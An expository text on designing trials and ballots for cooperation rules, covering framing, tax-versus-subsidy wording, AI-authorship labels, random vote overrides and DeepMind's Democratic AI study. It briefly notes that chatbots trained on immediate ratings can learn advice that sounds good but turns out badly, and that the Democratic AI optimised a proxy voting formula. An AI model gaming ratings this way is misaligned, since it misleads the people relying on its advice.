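People who train chatbots face a similar problem. A user who rates advice immediately is partly rating a guess about what will happen if they follow it. A system trained on such ratings can learn to give advice that sounds good but turns out badly. One proposed remedy is hindsight feedback, in which people see the real or simulated consequences before they rate the advice.

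This is the same idea as a trial before a vote, and it has the same weaknesses. A person who sees only the first consequences may reject advice that would have been better in the long run. Simulated consequences are quicker and cheaper, but they are only as accurate as the forecast behind them. For a rule, that forecast has to cover how a whole group will respond, so a bad simulation would replace the voters' forecasting errors with the designer's.

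### Setting the length, order and feedback

A trial should run until behaviour has settled under both rules. A fixed number of rounds is convenient, but it gives a rule that takes time to work no longer than one that works at once. The designer can instead set a stopping condition in advance, such as average contributions and earnings staying within a narrow range for several rounds. If people know when the trial will end, the designer should exclude the last round from this condition, because people often stop cooperating then.

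Half of the groups should start with each rule. If the order changes the vote by 22 points, running every group in the same order would shift the result about 11 points from that of a balanced design. If there is time, groups can also return to the first rule before voting, which makes it easier to tell the effect of the rule from a general decline.

If a rule depends on people expecting each other to cooperate, members should be able to say before the trial whether they intend to contribute. This might have helped the five groups that failed to coordinate in Barrett and Dannenberg's trial, although a statement people can make without giving anything up is a weaker signal than a vote.

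Before the vote, people should see round-by-round results for both rules, including how much earnings varied and how full contributors and free riders fared, because a single average would not show whether losses were temporary or who bore them. Voters also need to know how long the chosen rule will last and whether the same people will live under it.

A trial was probably too short if any of these is true:

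- Contributions, earnings or the amount of punishment were still changing when people voted.
- One rule comes out ahead over the whole trial and the other over the last few rounds.
- Groups that tried the rules in different orders vote very differently.
- People's forecasts for the next few rounds are far from what then happens.
- Support shifts a lot in a second vote after more rounds under the same rule.

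When a longer trial isn't possible, a group can adopt the rule provisionally and set a date for another vote. It should also try a rule that lost the first vote in this way, because a group that starts by rejecting a good rule may otherwise never find out what it missed.

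## Choosing the wording, the default and the label

Even people who have tried a rule must read a description of it before they vote, and the description can change the result. Researchers use the word "framing" for several different things. In the four-player game, for example, a designer could call the fine of 0.8 per token kept a "fine" or a "charge". They could start the group with the fine and ask whether to remove it, or start without it and ask whether to add it. They could also tell voters that an AI system designed it.

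Only changing the wording leaves everything else the same. A group that starts with the fine has experience of it, and may keep it by default if the vote is tied. Voters who are told that an AI system designed the fine have learned a fact about it, and may reasonably wonder whether the system works well and who is responsible for its mistakes.

### "Tax", "fee" and "additional payment"

Economists have often studied wording with Pigouvian taxes, which charge people for the harm their purchases do to others. *Do you not like Pigou, or do you not understand him?* (Kallbekken, Kroll and Cherry, 2011) measured support for such a charge in a laboratory market where some people's purchases imposed costs on others. The experiment varied the charge's name, who received the revenue and what participants learned about the charge's purpose. Calling it a "tax" rather than a "fee" seemed to lower support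 when the revenue did not go to a narrowly targeted group. *Pigouvian Policies in the Lab* (Kroll, Cherry and Kallbekken, 2017) described the label's effect as small.

The same three economists, Cherry, Kallbekken and Kroll, also found the opposite in *The Acceptability of Efficiency-enhancing Environmental Taxes, Subsidies and Regulation* (2012). They used the market that Dupoux and Ouvrard later adopted. Five self-interested buyers in this market should earn 55 tokens each without a policy and 70 with one. Participants read that they would "pay a tax" on each unit they bought in some sessions, and "make an additional payment" of the same size in others. The table shows how many votes each policy got when the alternative was no policy.

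| Policy | Generic wording | Wording that names the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 35.0% | 53.7% |
| Subsidy | 56.7% | 55.0% |
| Limit on purchases | 42.8% | 45.0% |

The two versions of the tax differ only in wording, and the difference in support is large enough to turn a clear defeat into a narrow win. But the 35 percent is based on 40 votes from only 20 people, who each voted twice, probably all in the same session. Their purchases between votes also affected one another's earnings, so one unusual session could explain much of the gap. Cherry and colleagues suggest that the result differs from earlier ones because they used the label differently and offered a different alternative to the tax. The phrase "additional payment" may also sound odd.

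Outside the laboratory, Baranzini and Carattini (2016), in *Effectiveness, earmarking and labeling*, questioned 338 people in the streets of Geneva about a charge on carbon emissions. About half answered questions about a "carbon tax" and the rest about a "climate contribution", which got more support. The two names differ slightly in meaning, though, because "climate contribution" indicates what the charge is for and may make it sound voluntary.

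There is decent evidence that a name can matter, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict. A designer who replaces "tax" with a blander word can't assume that support will rise, or that responses to the new wording show what people really think.

### Same payoffs, different starting point

A tax on buying and a subsidy for not buying look like different policies, but in the market used by Cherry and colleagues they paid exactly the same. Suppose buyer $i$ buys $q_i$ of a possible eight units, and the five buyers together buy $Q$. Under the tax, the buyer pays 12 tokens per unit and gets back a fifth of the revenue. Under the subsidy, the buyer receives 12 tokens for each unit not bought and pays a fifth of the total cost. The net transfers are

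$$\underbrace{-12q_i + \frac{12Q}{5}}_{\text{tax}} \;=\; \underbrace{12(8-q_i) - \frac{12(40-Q)}{5}}_{\text{subsidy}} \;=\; 12\left(\frac{Q}{5} - q_i\right).$$

The tax and the subsidy both benefit people who buy less than the average and hurt people who buy more. Yet when the alternative was no policy, the subsidy got 55.7 percent of the votes and the tax got 47.5 percent. Across all the votes, Cherry and colleagues estimate that the subsidy was 13 points more popular.

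The alternative on the ballot mattered even more. When voters chose between the full subsidy and a subsidy half as large, 85.7 percent chose the full one. Yet it was worth only 5 tokens more to each buyer than the half subsidy, while it was worth 15 tokens more than no policy. Many people who rejected the full subsidy in favor of no policy therefore seem to have objected to having a policy at all rather than to its size.

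The limit on purchases also leads to 70 tokens each if everyone buys four units, but nobody can buy a fifth, whereas under the tax they can if they pay for it. Cherry and colleagues estimate that the limit was 21 points less popular than the tax, which they attribute to a dislike of coercion. This estimate is uncertain because participants always voted on the limit in the middle of the session, which makes its unpopularity hard to separate from the effect of order, and because the gap was only 3 points without the statistical adjustments. Kroll and colleagues report a later experiment with 160 people in which the limit did slightly better than the tax against no policy (51.2 percent compared with 47.5).

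*Can Policy Packaging Help Overcome Pigouvian Tax Aversion?* (Andreassen, Kallbekken and Rosendahl, 2023) provides better evidence on taxes and subsidies. In its experiment, 1,641 people in Britain took part in a similar market in groups of three. Each person could buy up to six units at 40 tokens each, and each unit bought cost the other two group members 20 tokens each. Self-interested players should buy five units without a policy, earning 50 tokens, but three with one, earning 90. Each participant voted on one of five proposals, all of which paid the same for the same behaviour.

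| Tax per unit bought | Subsidy per unit not bought | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 15.7% |
| 30 | 10 | 26.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 36.3% |
| 10 | 30 | 47.9% |
| 0 | 40 | 54.5% |

Support rose almost linearly as subsidy replaced tax. An even mixture got about the average of the support for the tax alone and the subsidy alone, so combining them brought no extra support.

The 39-point gap may reflect what voters expected to earn, so it should not be read as an effect of wording. Before the vote, participants learned only that "personal transfers" between members would balance the group's budget. They had to guess how much of the others' tax they would receive, or how much of the others' subsidy they would have to fund. The actual share was half in both cases. If everyone buys three units, a voter who forgets about these transfers expects to end up with −30 tokens under the tax and 210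 under the subsidy. To prefer the tax to the 50 tokens they would earn without it, voters have to expect to receive at least a third of the tax the other two pay.

People's expectations fit this explanation. Participants who voted on the tax alone expected a smaller share of the revenue than those who voted on a mixture, even though the payoffs were identical. Unlike many of Dal Bó and colleagues' voters, they didn't doubt that the tax would work, and 93 percent expected it to reduce purchases, compared with 66 percent for the subsidy.

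*The Role of Budgetary Information in the Preference for Externality-Correcting Subsidies* (Heres, Kallbekken and Galarraga, 2015) also found more support for subsidies than for equivalent taxes, and the gap was wider when people knew less about where the money would go. The preference for subsidies is consistent with loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain, because a tax takes away some of what people have while a subsidy adds to it.

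Another option is to work out the net payment for voters. In *Policy Blind Spots*, Vora asked a national sample of Americans in 2023 about a carbon "fee and dividend", in which everyone pays for their emissions and receives an equal share of the revenue. Support was 48 percent. It was 83 percent for a "penalty and reward", in which people with above-average emissions pay and people with below-average emissions receive money. At equal rates the two are the same policy, as the equation above shows. Adding sentences to explain the dividend raised support by at most 3 points. The gap between the two versions was largest among people who had ignored such returned money in abstract puzzles, so much of it probably reflects easier arithmetic. But Vora changed the name and the structure together, so some of the gap may arise because "reward" is a more attractive word than "fee".

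A designer can also move the actual starting point, as Dal Bó and colleagues did when they reversed the starting game. The default on a ballot is easy to overlook. Andreassen and colleagues asked people whether to keep the rules as they were or introduce a new policy, which differs slightly from asking which of two rules they prefer. It is better to draw the starting rule at random for each group, describe both rules in full, and say what happens in a tie.

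### Telling people that an AI system wrote the rule

There is little evidence on how naming an AI as a rule's author affects people's votes. There seems to be no published experiment in which people voted on the same rule for a cooperation game with only the named author varied.

The closest study measures obedience rather than support. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans 20 coins worth 10 cents each, which disappeared one per second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep the remaining coins, but the rule was to wait until a sign changed. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so obeying cost $1.20, and there was no penalty for breaking the rule. Among participants who read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3 percent obeyed, compared with 63.9 percent of those who read that another survey participant had chosen it.

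With about 490 people in each group, the true difference could be around 6 points in either direction. The comparison also somewhat favored ChatGPT, because the alternative was another survey participant, who has no particular authority. People might react differently if the alternative were an elected council or a committee of their colleagues.

Two experiments attached the label to a message about a policy. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people a news article about a proposed policy. Labelling the article as AI-generated made it seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result with 1,601 Americans, who read policy arguments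 attributed to an AI model, to a human expert or to nobody. The AI label called the model an "expert", which is a fairly flattering description. In both experiments the AI system was only the source of the message, and people can distrust a source without opposing the policy.

When AI takes part in the decision itself, the results are more mixed:

- Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. They saw a purely human decision as slightly more legitimate in how it took account of citizens' views, but there was no detectable difference in how they judged the procedure or the outcome.
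- Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, let people choose who would redistribute their earnings. More than 60 percent chose an algorithm over a human, but people then rated the humans' decisions more favourably.
- *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that for many tasks, such as summarising arguments, people preferred to join discussions in which humans did the work.

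These effects reflect more than the label, because having an AI system decide or moderate is a different procedure from having a person do it. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from the wider literature that attitudes towards AI depend on context and can change with the design.

*Prompting Democracy* (Galasso and colleagues, 2026) should provide more direct evidence. It is a field experiment on an Italian platform where citizens write and vote on policy proposals. From June to September 2026, the platform randomly showed or hid tags saying whether each proposal was AI-assisted or self-authored. The registered plan is to compare how often users support, comment on and share proposals with and without the tags. *Endogenous AI-tocracy* (Bai, Wei and Xue, 2023) is a registered experiment in which groups vote on whether an AI system should score members'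 contributions, with fines for low scores in one version. Because the alternative is no scoring at all, a vote against AI scoring could reflect a dislike of AI or a dislike of being scored.

For now, a designer shouldn't assume that the words "AI system" will sink a proposal, or that they will make no difference.

### A split-wording test

A designer can measure the effect of wording directly by describing one rule in two ways and showing each description to a random half of the voters. The payoffs must be identical, so the designer should calculate what each person would earn under both descriptions for every combination of choices, not just the expected ones. In Cherry and colleagues' market, the tax and subsidy pass this check, but the limit on purchases fails it. Both descriptions should also say where any money goes, or the test will pick up people's guesses about that, as it would have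 in Andreassen and colleagues' experiment.

Each person should see only one version, because seeing one may affect how they judge the other. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a study in which people who had first considered the limitations of human recruiters viewed AI more favourably. Someone who reads both versions may also notice that they describe the same rule and try to answer consistently. If participants discuss the rule or play together before voting, the designer should assign whole groups to a wording and compare many groups, so that one unusual session doesn't distort the results.

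If $s(w)$ is the share who would support the rule under wording $w$, then for any two wordings $a$ and $b$,

$$\max_w s(w) - \min_w s(w) \;\geq\; |s(a) - s(b)|.$$

The difference in results between two wordings is a lower bound on how much wording can change the result, because an untested wording might change it more. A difference of zero doesn't show that wording has no effect. Even between the two wordings tested, some people may have moved towards the rule and others away from it, so that the shifts cancelled out.

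The observed gap also includes chance. With $n$ people voting independently in each half, its 95 percent margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(a)(1-s(a)) + s(b)(1-s(b))}{n}}.$$

If each half has 200 people, and 55 percent of one half and 40 percent of the other support the rule, the gap is 15 points with a margin of error of about 10. The designer can safely conclude that wording moves the result by at least 5 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points when support is near 50 percent, the designer needs about 390 people in each half.

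If both halves support the rule by a clear majority, the wording probably doesn't matter much to the decision. If one half accepts it and the other rejects it, the designer should publish both results rather than the average, because the average doesn't show how people voted on either wording.

The same test works for an AI author. One group reads that an AI system designed the rule, and another reads that a named committee did. A third group, told nothing about the author, helps to show whether one label lowers support or the other raises it. Everyone should get the same forecast of how the rule will perform, so that participants are less likely to treat the label as a hint about quality. Both labels also have to be true, which is possible if the AI system and the committee each proposed the rule independently.

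### When the real rule will have a loaded name

Researchers often prefer neutral wording, which is right for some purposes. In a study of how people weigh earnings against the risk of a fine, a word like "punishment" only adds noise. But a poll meant to predict whether a town will vote for a congestion tax should say "congestion tax", because voters will read that term on the ballot and hear it from the tax's opponents.

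A loaded name can also carry accurate information. People understand that they will have to pay a "tax", but they may think that they can decline a "contribution". If their support depends on that misunderstanding, they are voting for a different rule from the one they will get. Labels for a rule's author can also leave out information that affects votes. The AI system that designed redistribution rules for a game was presented to players as a "referee". That is fine for comparing the rules, but it doesn't show much about how people would vote if they knew the referee was an AI system. If the public will eventually find out that an AI system wrote a rule, it is better to learn their reaction before the vote.

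Trials can make people more willing to vote for a tax, so they may also weaken the effect of its name. A designer can check this by repeating the split-wording test after a trial. If support no longer differs between the wordings, the loaded name is mainly an obstacle to getting the rule adopted. If it still differs, people will probably keep objecting to the name for as long as the rule lasts.

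## Separating the effect of a rule from the effect of choosing it

Suppose several online forums vote to fine members who never help with moderation, and the fine works well. The company that runs the forums then imposes the same fine on all its other forums, with disappointing results. The members who voted for the fine may already have been more willing to help. The vote also showed them that others were willing, and they may have felt more bound by a rule they had chosen themselves.

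In Dannenberg and Gallier's terms, the members' greater keenness is a selection effect, and their response to what the vote revealed is an information effect. The institution effect is the fine's effect on behaviour, whoever introduces it. The democracy effect is whatever having a say adds when the rule, the people and their information are the same.

Someone who uses the rule elsewhere can rely on the institution effect, but not on the selection effect unless the new group is just as cooperative. Publishing a poll might reproduce some of the information effect, but only a vote that counts can produce the democracy effect.

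### Strong rules and weak rules

When a fine makes contributing the most profitable choice, a vote for it can raise contributions only slightly. With Tyran and Feld's large fine, contributions were 96 percent when groups had voted for it and 93 percent when the experimenters had imposed it.

The gap can be much bigger under weaker rules. In a 2002 experiment by the same two economists, contributions under a non-deterrent fine were 71 percent when players had chosen the fine and 38 percent when they had not. Gürerk and colleagues also found that peer punishment worked much better for players who had moved into it than for players assigned to it, although those who moved had also chosen their companions.

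Of the 26 comparisons that Dannenberg and Gallier list, 12 show clearly more cooperation under the chosen rule, 13 show little or no difference, and one shows less. We can't tell from these raw differences which effects are responsible.

### Overriding the vote at random

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found a way to remove the selection effect. They used a prisoner's dilemma and a version that fined players 12 points for defecting while the other player cooperated.

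| Your choice | The other player's choice | Your points without the fine | Your points with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 10 | 10 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 60 | 48 |
| Defect | Defect | 40 | 40 |

With the fine, a player earns more points by cooperating if the other player cooperates, but still earns more by defecting if the other defects. For a player who cares only about points, the fine therefore makes cooperating worthwhile only if they think the other player is at least 94 percent likely to cooperate.

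The experiment had five steps:

1. In groups of four, 276 students at Brown University played ten rounds without the fine, changing partners within the group. Cooperation fell from 32 percent in the first round to 7 percent in the tenth.
2. Each student voted on whether to have the fine for the next ten rounds, and 53 percent voted for it.
3. For each group, the computer decided at random whether to count the votes. If it counted them, the majority won, with the computer breaking ties. If it didn't, it picked one of the two games at random.
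4. The students learned which game they would play and whether their votes had decided it, but not how many people had voted each way.
5. They played ten more rounds.

The table shows how many students cooperated in the first round after the vote.

| Game and who chose it | Voted for the fine | Voted against the fine | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, chosen by the group | 82% | 41% | 72% |
| Fine, imposed by the computer | 58% | 42% | 50% |
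| No fine, chosen by the group | 24% | 15% | 18% |
| No fine, imposed by the computer | 24% | 4% | 15% |

Supporters of the fine made up 76 percent of the students in groups that chose it but only 52 percent of those in groups that had it imposed, so comparing the 72 percent with the 50 percent would be misleading. It is better to compare people who voted the same way. The computer's draw came after the vote and didn't depend on it, so supporters whose votes counted should be similar, on average, to supporters whose votes didn't. Both had cooperated rarely in the round before the vote (5 and 9 percent). With the fine in place, 82 percent of supporters whose votes counted cooperated, compared with 58 percent of those whose votes didn't. Among opponents of the fine, it made no difference in that round who had chosen it.

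The same figures can be used to split up the whole difference between groups that adopted the fine and groups that rejected it, which is 72.2 − 17.5 = 54.7 percentage points. Supporters made up 76 percent of the students in the first set of groups and 31 percent in the second. Without the fine, supporters cooperated 9.5 points more often than opponents, so the selection effect is

$$(0.76 - 0.31) \times 9.5 \approx 4 \text{ points}.$$

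The institution effect is the change that the fine caused when the computer imposed it, using the same mix of voters as in the groups that adopted it:

$$0.76 \times (57.6 - 23.5) + 0.24 \times (41.9 - 3.8) \approx 35 \text{ points}.$$

That leaves about 15 points for information and having a say. (Dal Bó and colleagues give 36 points for the fine and 14 for this remainder, but 35 and 15 follow from the cooperation rates they report.) The fine itself therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the difference, and selection for less than a tenth.

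Dal Bó and colleagues ran new sessions with 148 students to separate the effect of information about the votes from the effect of having a say. This time the computer was set to ignore the votes 90 percent of the time, and it showed each group whether at least two or at most two members had voted for the fine. In the original sessions, students whose group had adopted the fine could already work out that at least two members had voted for it. When the fine was imposed in the new sessions, 62.5 percent of its supporters cooperated after learning that at least two members had voted for it, and 64 percent did after learning that at most two had. Both figures are well below 82 percent, and they attribute only about a fifth of the original gap to information.

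The experiment is ingenious, but its evidence for a democracy effect is weaker than it looks. The 82 percent comes from 55 people in 18 groups, and the new sessions reused that figure for comparison instead of measuring it again. When Dal Bó and colleagues allowed for similarities between members of the same group, the 24-point gap had a margin of error of about 24 points. They also compared groups that had split two against two, where only luck determined what happened next. Over the last ten rounds, cooperation was 52 percent in the six such groups that got the fine through the vote and 44 percent in the five that had it imposed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

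The students in the comparison group had also voted and then seen the computer discard their votes. If that annoyed them, part of the gap reflects the harm of being ignored rather than the benefit of having a say. Adding groups that never vote would help separate the two effects.

### When having a say adds nothing

Gallier (2017), in *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games*, applied the random override to a fine of 4 tokens, the same size as Tyran and Feld's small fine. When the computer overrode the votes, it also decided at random whether to tell the group the result. Gallier could therefore compare people who had voted the same way, had the same information and played under the same rule.

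Groups that adopted the fine contributed more than groups that rejected it. Dannenberg and Gallier attribute only 5 percent of the difference to having a say, compared with 45 percent to information, 32 percent to the fine itself and 21 percent to selection. A revised version of Gallier's paper attributes more of the difference to the fine, but still finds no overall effect of having a say.

This average conceals two opposing effects on people who were outvoted. Learning that the rest of their group had outvoted them tended to make them contribute less. If the vote had decided the rule, this drop was offset, and people were more willing to follow a rule they had opposed. An organisation that publishes a poll showing majority support and then imposes the rule on its own authority may therefore lose the cooperation of opponents who would have accepted a binding vote.

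*Cooperation and authoritarian values* (Vollan, Landmann and colleagues, 2017) found no benefit from choosing a weak fine in China either. Contributions were 59 percent when groups had voted for the fine and 60 percent when it was imposed. Groups that rejected the fine contributed 38 percent, compared with 47 percent when there was no fine and no vote. The fine itself explains 13 points of the 21-point difference between groups that adopted it and groups that rejected it. The other 8 points come from groups contributing less after voting the fine down.

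Vollan and colleagues think respect for authority explains this result. Their participants were students at a leading Beijing university and migrant workers at a company that emphasised Confucian values. The higher cooperation under imposed rules came from participants who put more value on obeying authority, while the others cooperated more when the group had voted.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, since Gallier's participants were German students. In *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, Markussen and Tyran (2023) review many experiments in which people cooperated more under rules they had chosen, but also a considerable number that found no clear effect, and conclude that the benefit is not general. It seems to be larger in small groups. In an experiment by Thomas Jensen and Markussen, it was much larger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, probably because a vote in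 a small group reveals more about the people you are about to play with. In another experiment, voting raised contributions only when players could also talk to each other.

### People may enforce a chosen rule differently

Dal Bó and colleagues, Gallier, and Vollan and colleagues all used automatic fines, so the penalty was the same whether or not people had chosen the rule. When a person sets the punishments instead, the vote can change how harsh they are.

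In *Institutional Endogeneity and Third-party Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, Marcin, Robalo and Tausch (2016) had groups of three vote on whether to let a fourth person punish free riders, and overrode some of the votes at random. If all three players cooperated, each earned 126 points. A lone free rider earned 154, and the punisher could take away at most 27, so free riding still earned at least 1 point more than cooperating.

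In groups where most people wanted a punisher, the punishers set penalties averaging 40.2 percent of the maximum (about 11 points per free rider) when the computer had imposed a punisher, but only 14.4 percent (about 4 points) when the vote had decided. The milder punishments were also more effective at getting free riders to contribute.

Contributions started higher in the groups that had chosen a punisher, but harsher punishments eventually raised contributions further in the other groups. Over the whole game, the two arrangements were equally efficient, even though the vote led to much gentler treatment of free riders. Measuring efficiency alone would miss this difference, so a study of rules that people enforce should also record how harshly they enforce them.

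### Does letting people choose beat imposing the rule?

A rule may work best for groups that choose it, but some groups will reject it and often do badly. To decide whether to offer a choice, a designer has to count both. Let $C$ be the average contribution in groups that adopt the rule, $R$ the average in groups that reject it, and $I$ the average when somebody imposes it on everyone. If a share $p$ of groups adopts the rule, offering a choice leads to higher contributions when

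$$pC + (1-p)R > I, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{I - R}{C - R}.$$

The table applies this to four fines.

| Rule | Chosen | Imposed | Rejected | Share of groups that must adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fine (Tyran and Feld) | 96% | 93% | 15% | 96% |
| Small fine (Tyran and Feld) | 64% | 38% | 22% | 38% |
| Small fine (Feld and Tyran's 2002 experiment) | 71% | 38% | 24% | 30% |
| Small fine in China (Vollan and colleagues) | 59% | 60% | 38% | No share is enough |

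Letting groups choose the large fine helps only if almost all of them adopt it, because each group that rejects it loses far more than each adopting group gains by choosing it. For the small fines in the second and third rows, letting groups choose helps even if most reject the fine. Tyran and Feld's players contributed 47 percent on average when they could vote on the small fine, including those in groups that rejected it, and less than 40 percent when they couldn't vote.

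That result is unusual, though. Dannenberg and Gallier's survey includes 17 comparisons of this kind. Offering a choice clearly increased cooperation in two of them, made little difference or helped slightly in six, and reduced cooperation in nine. Dannenberg and Gallier recommend letting people choose only when most are likely to adopt the rule.

The case for imposing rules is weaker than this count suggests. In most of these experiments the imposed rule was reasonably good, but a real authority may pick a bad rule or enforce it badly. Groups that reject a good rule at first may also adopt it later if they get another vote. But a designer can't assume that $C$ will stay the same as more groups adopt the rule. If a campaign persuades reluctant groups to vote for it, they will probably contribute less than the groups that wanted it from the start.

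### Adding a random override to a study

A designer who has many groups can find out how much of a rule's success depends on the vote:

1. Tell people before they vote that a random draw may set their votes aside, and give the odds. An honest vote is still in their interest, because it matters only if the votes count.
2. Hold a secret vote in each group and record how each person voted.
3. Draw at random which groups' votes will count. For the remaining groups, draw the rule at random too.
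4. Tell every group which rule it has and whether its vote decided this. Give all groups the same kind of information about the votes, or withhold the result from some of the overridden groups at random, as Gallier did.
5. Compare people who voted the same way and have the same rule and information, starting with the first round. After that, supporters in groups that chose the rule will have met more fellow supporters, which can raise their cooperation further.

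The main drawback is the number of people needed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in cooperation from 60 to 70 percent, the designer needs about 350 supporters under the chosen rule and another 350 under the imposed one, and more if members of a group influence each other. Gallier had an additional problem, because 73 percent of participants voted for the fine and few groups rejected it. Changing the odds of an override partway through the study helped balance the numbers.

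Neither Gallier nor Dal Bó and colleagues told participants the odds. The instructions said only that the computer would choose at random, which was true even when it was set to ignore 90 percent of votes, but many people would take "at random" to mean a coin toss. This misunderstanding may be tolerable in a half-hour experiment about small sums. But employees who found out that their votes on a new pay rule had only a 10 percent chance of counting would have good reason to feel cheated, and might not trust the next vote.

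Some overrides are unacceptable even when the odds are stated. Nobody should set aside a referendum that people believe is binding, impose a fine that some participants can't afford, or withhold a rule that protects people from serious harm. An override is easier to justify if everyone has agreed to it, both rules are tolerable, and the group's vote takes effect after a short trial.

Researchers can also avoid overruling anyone. Vollan and colleagues asked participants what they would contribute for each possible number of votes in favour, and then paid them according to the actual vote. This works well for a short game, but people may not be able to predict how they would behave under a workplace rule.

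Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2024), in *The democracy effect*, propose a statistical method that doesn't require votes from the people who have the rule imposed on them. The researcher takes the groups that chose the rule and reweights their supporters and opponents to match the whole population. In the Brown experiment, 53 percent of all students supported the fine, so cooperation under the chosen fine becomes

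$$0.53 \times 82 + 0.47 \times 41 \approx 63 \text{ percent},$$

compared with 50 percent when the computer imposed it. An earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, in *The Democracy Effect*, also applied the method to a task in which nobody's pay depended on how hard others worked, and found no benefit from having a say. The method removes selection but not information, and it still requires imposing the rule on some groups at random.

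These methods are of little use to a town or company voting once on a single rule, because it has nothing to compare the result with. It can still ask people how they voted and track whether supporters and opponents comply. But if the rule succeeds, it won't know whether the rule would have worked without a vote, so other towns should be cautious about imposing the rule without one.

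## A worked case: an AI system that designed rules to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trained an AI system to design a rule that people would vote for. The AI's rule got more votes overall than each rule they compared it with, but its lead over the strongest rival came mostly from groups in which all players had the same endowment.

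### The game and the rival rules

Four players put coins into a fund for ten rounds, and the experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6. One player received 10 coins a round. The other three each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, with the same amount for all three. The rule decided how to divide the fund, and it always had to hand out all of it. Koster and colleagues started with three rules named after political philosophies:

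- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone gets an equal share, as in the ordinary public goods game.
- **Libertarian:** each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** players share the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment they gave, so 2 coins out of 4 count as much as 5 out of 10.

The table shows what players earn in a round when the richer player has 10 coins, the poorer players have 4 each, and the poorer players contribute everything.

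| Rule | Richer player gives 10: richer / each poorer | Richer player gives 0: richer / each poorer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 8.8 / 8.8 | 14.8 / 4.8 |
| Libertarian | 16 / 6.4 | 10 / 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 8.8 / 8.8 | 10 / 6.4 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player loses 1.2 coins by contributing everything, while each poorer player gains 2.4 from it. People's behavior roughly matched these incentives. In a first experiment with 756 players, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat. Richer players contributed more over time under the libertarian rule and less under the strict egalitarian one.

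The three rules belong to a larger family. Let $c_i$ be player $i$'s contribution and $\rho_i = c_i/e_i$ the fraction of the endowment contributed. Let $c_{-i}$ and $\rho_{-i}$ be the averages of these for the other three players, and $C$ and $P$ the totals for all four. The payout from the fund is

$$y_i = v\,y_i^{\text{rel}} + (1-v)\,y_i^{\text{abs}},$$

$$y_i^{\text{abs}} = r\,[w c_i + (1-w)c_{-i}], \qquad y_i^{\text{rel}} = r\,\frac{C}{P}\,[w\rho_i + (1-w)\rho_{-i}].$$

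The number $w$ sets how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution, and $v$ sets how much weight the rule gives to the fraction contributed instead of the number of coins. The libertarian rule has $w=1$ and $v=0$, the liberal egalitarian rule has $w=1$ and $v=1$, and the strict egalitarian rule has $w=1/4$ with any $v$.

### Training on virtual players

An AI system needs millions of practice games, far more than people can play. Koster and colleagues therefore used simulated players, in a loop with four steps:

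1. **Collect human play.** The training data came from 4,809 ten-round games under various rules and endowments.
2. **Build virtual players.** A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, learned to predict each person's next contribution from the game so far. A separate formula predicted votes.
3. **Optimise the rule.** The virtual players first voted between rules from the family above, and the liberal egalitarian rule beat all the others. A second neural network then divided the fund in simulated games and adjusted itself to win more virtual votes against that rule.
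4. **Test it on new people.** The results became training data for the next turn of the loop.

The voting formula deserves a close look, because it determined what the AI system was trying to achieve. A virtual player chose rule A over rule B with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(S_A - S_B)}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{y_{i,t}}{e_i}.$$

If rule A pays a player one coin more than rule B over the whole game, that player votes for A 67 percent of the time with an endowment of 2 and 53 percent of the time with an endowment of 10. The system could therefore win the most votes per coin by paying poorer players.

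$S$ also leaves out the coins that players kept. Someone who contributes 10 coins and gets 10 back earns the same as someone who keeps 10, but the formula scores the first result much better. This gave the AI system an incentive to favour rules that drew out large contributions, whether or not they made players richer.

Koster and colleagues chose this formula because payouts relative to endowment had best predicted real votes in their pilot experiments. In training, the AI maximised the output of this formula, which was fitted to human votes, rather than the votes themselves. This qualifies the claim by Oliver Hauser, one of the team, in a University of Exeter (2022) announcement that the AI found its policies only "by learning to maximise human votes".

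### How people voted

New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (preprint, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) includes the vote counts for each endowment. The table gives the share of votes that went to the AI's rule.

| Coins of each poorer player | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against a rule trained on "rational" players |
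|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| 10 (all equal) | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 48.0% |
| **All groups** | **66.1%** | **60.8%** | **53.8%** | **57.2%** |

The published paper gives almost the same totals: 66.2, 60.8, 54.5 and 57.2 percent. The 54.5 percent is 951 votes divided by 1,744. But the counts for the five endowments add up to 1,768 votes, which also fits the paper's total number of participants, so the correct figure is probably 53.8 percent.

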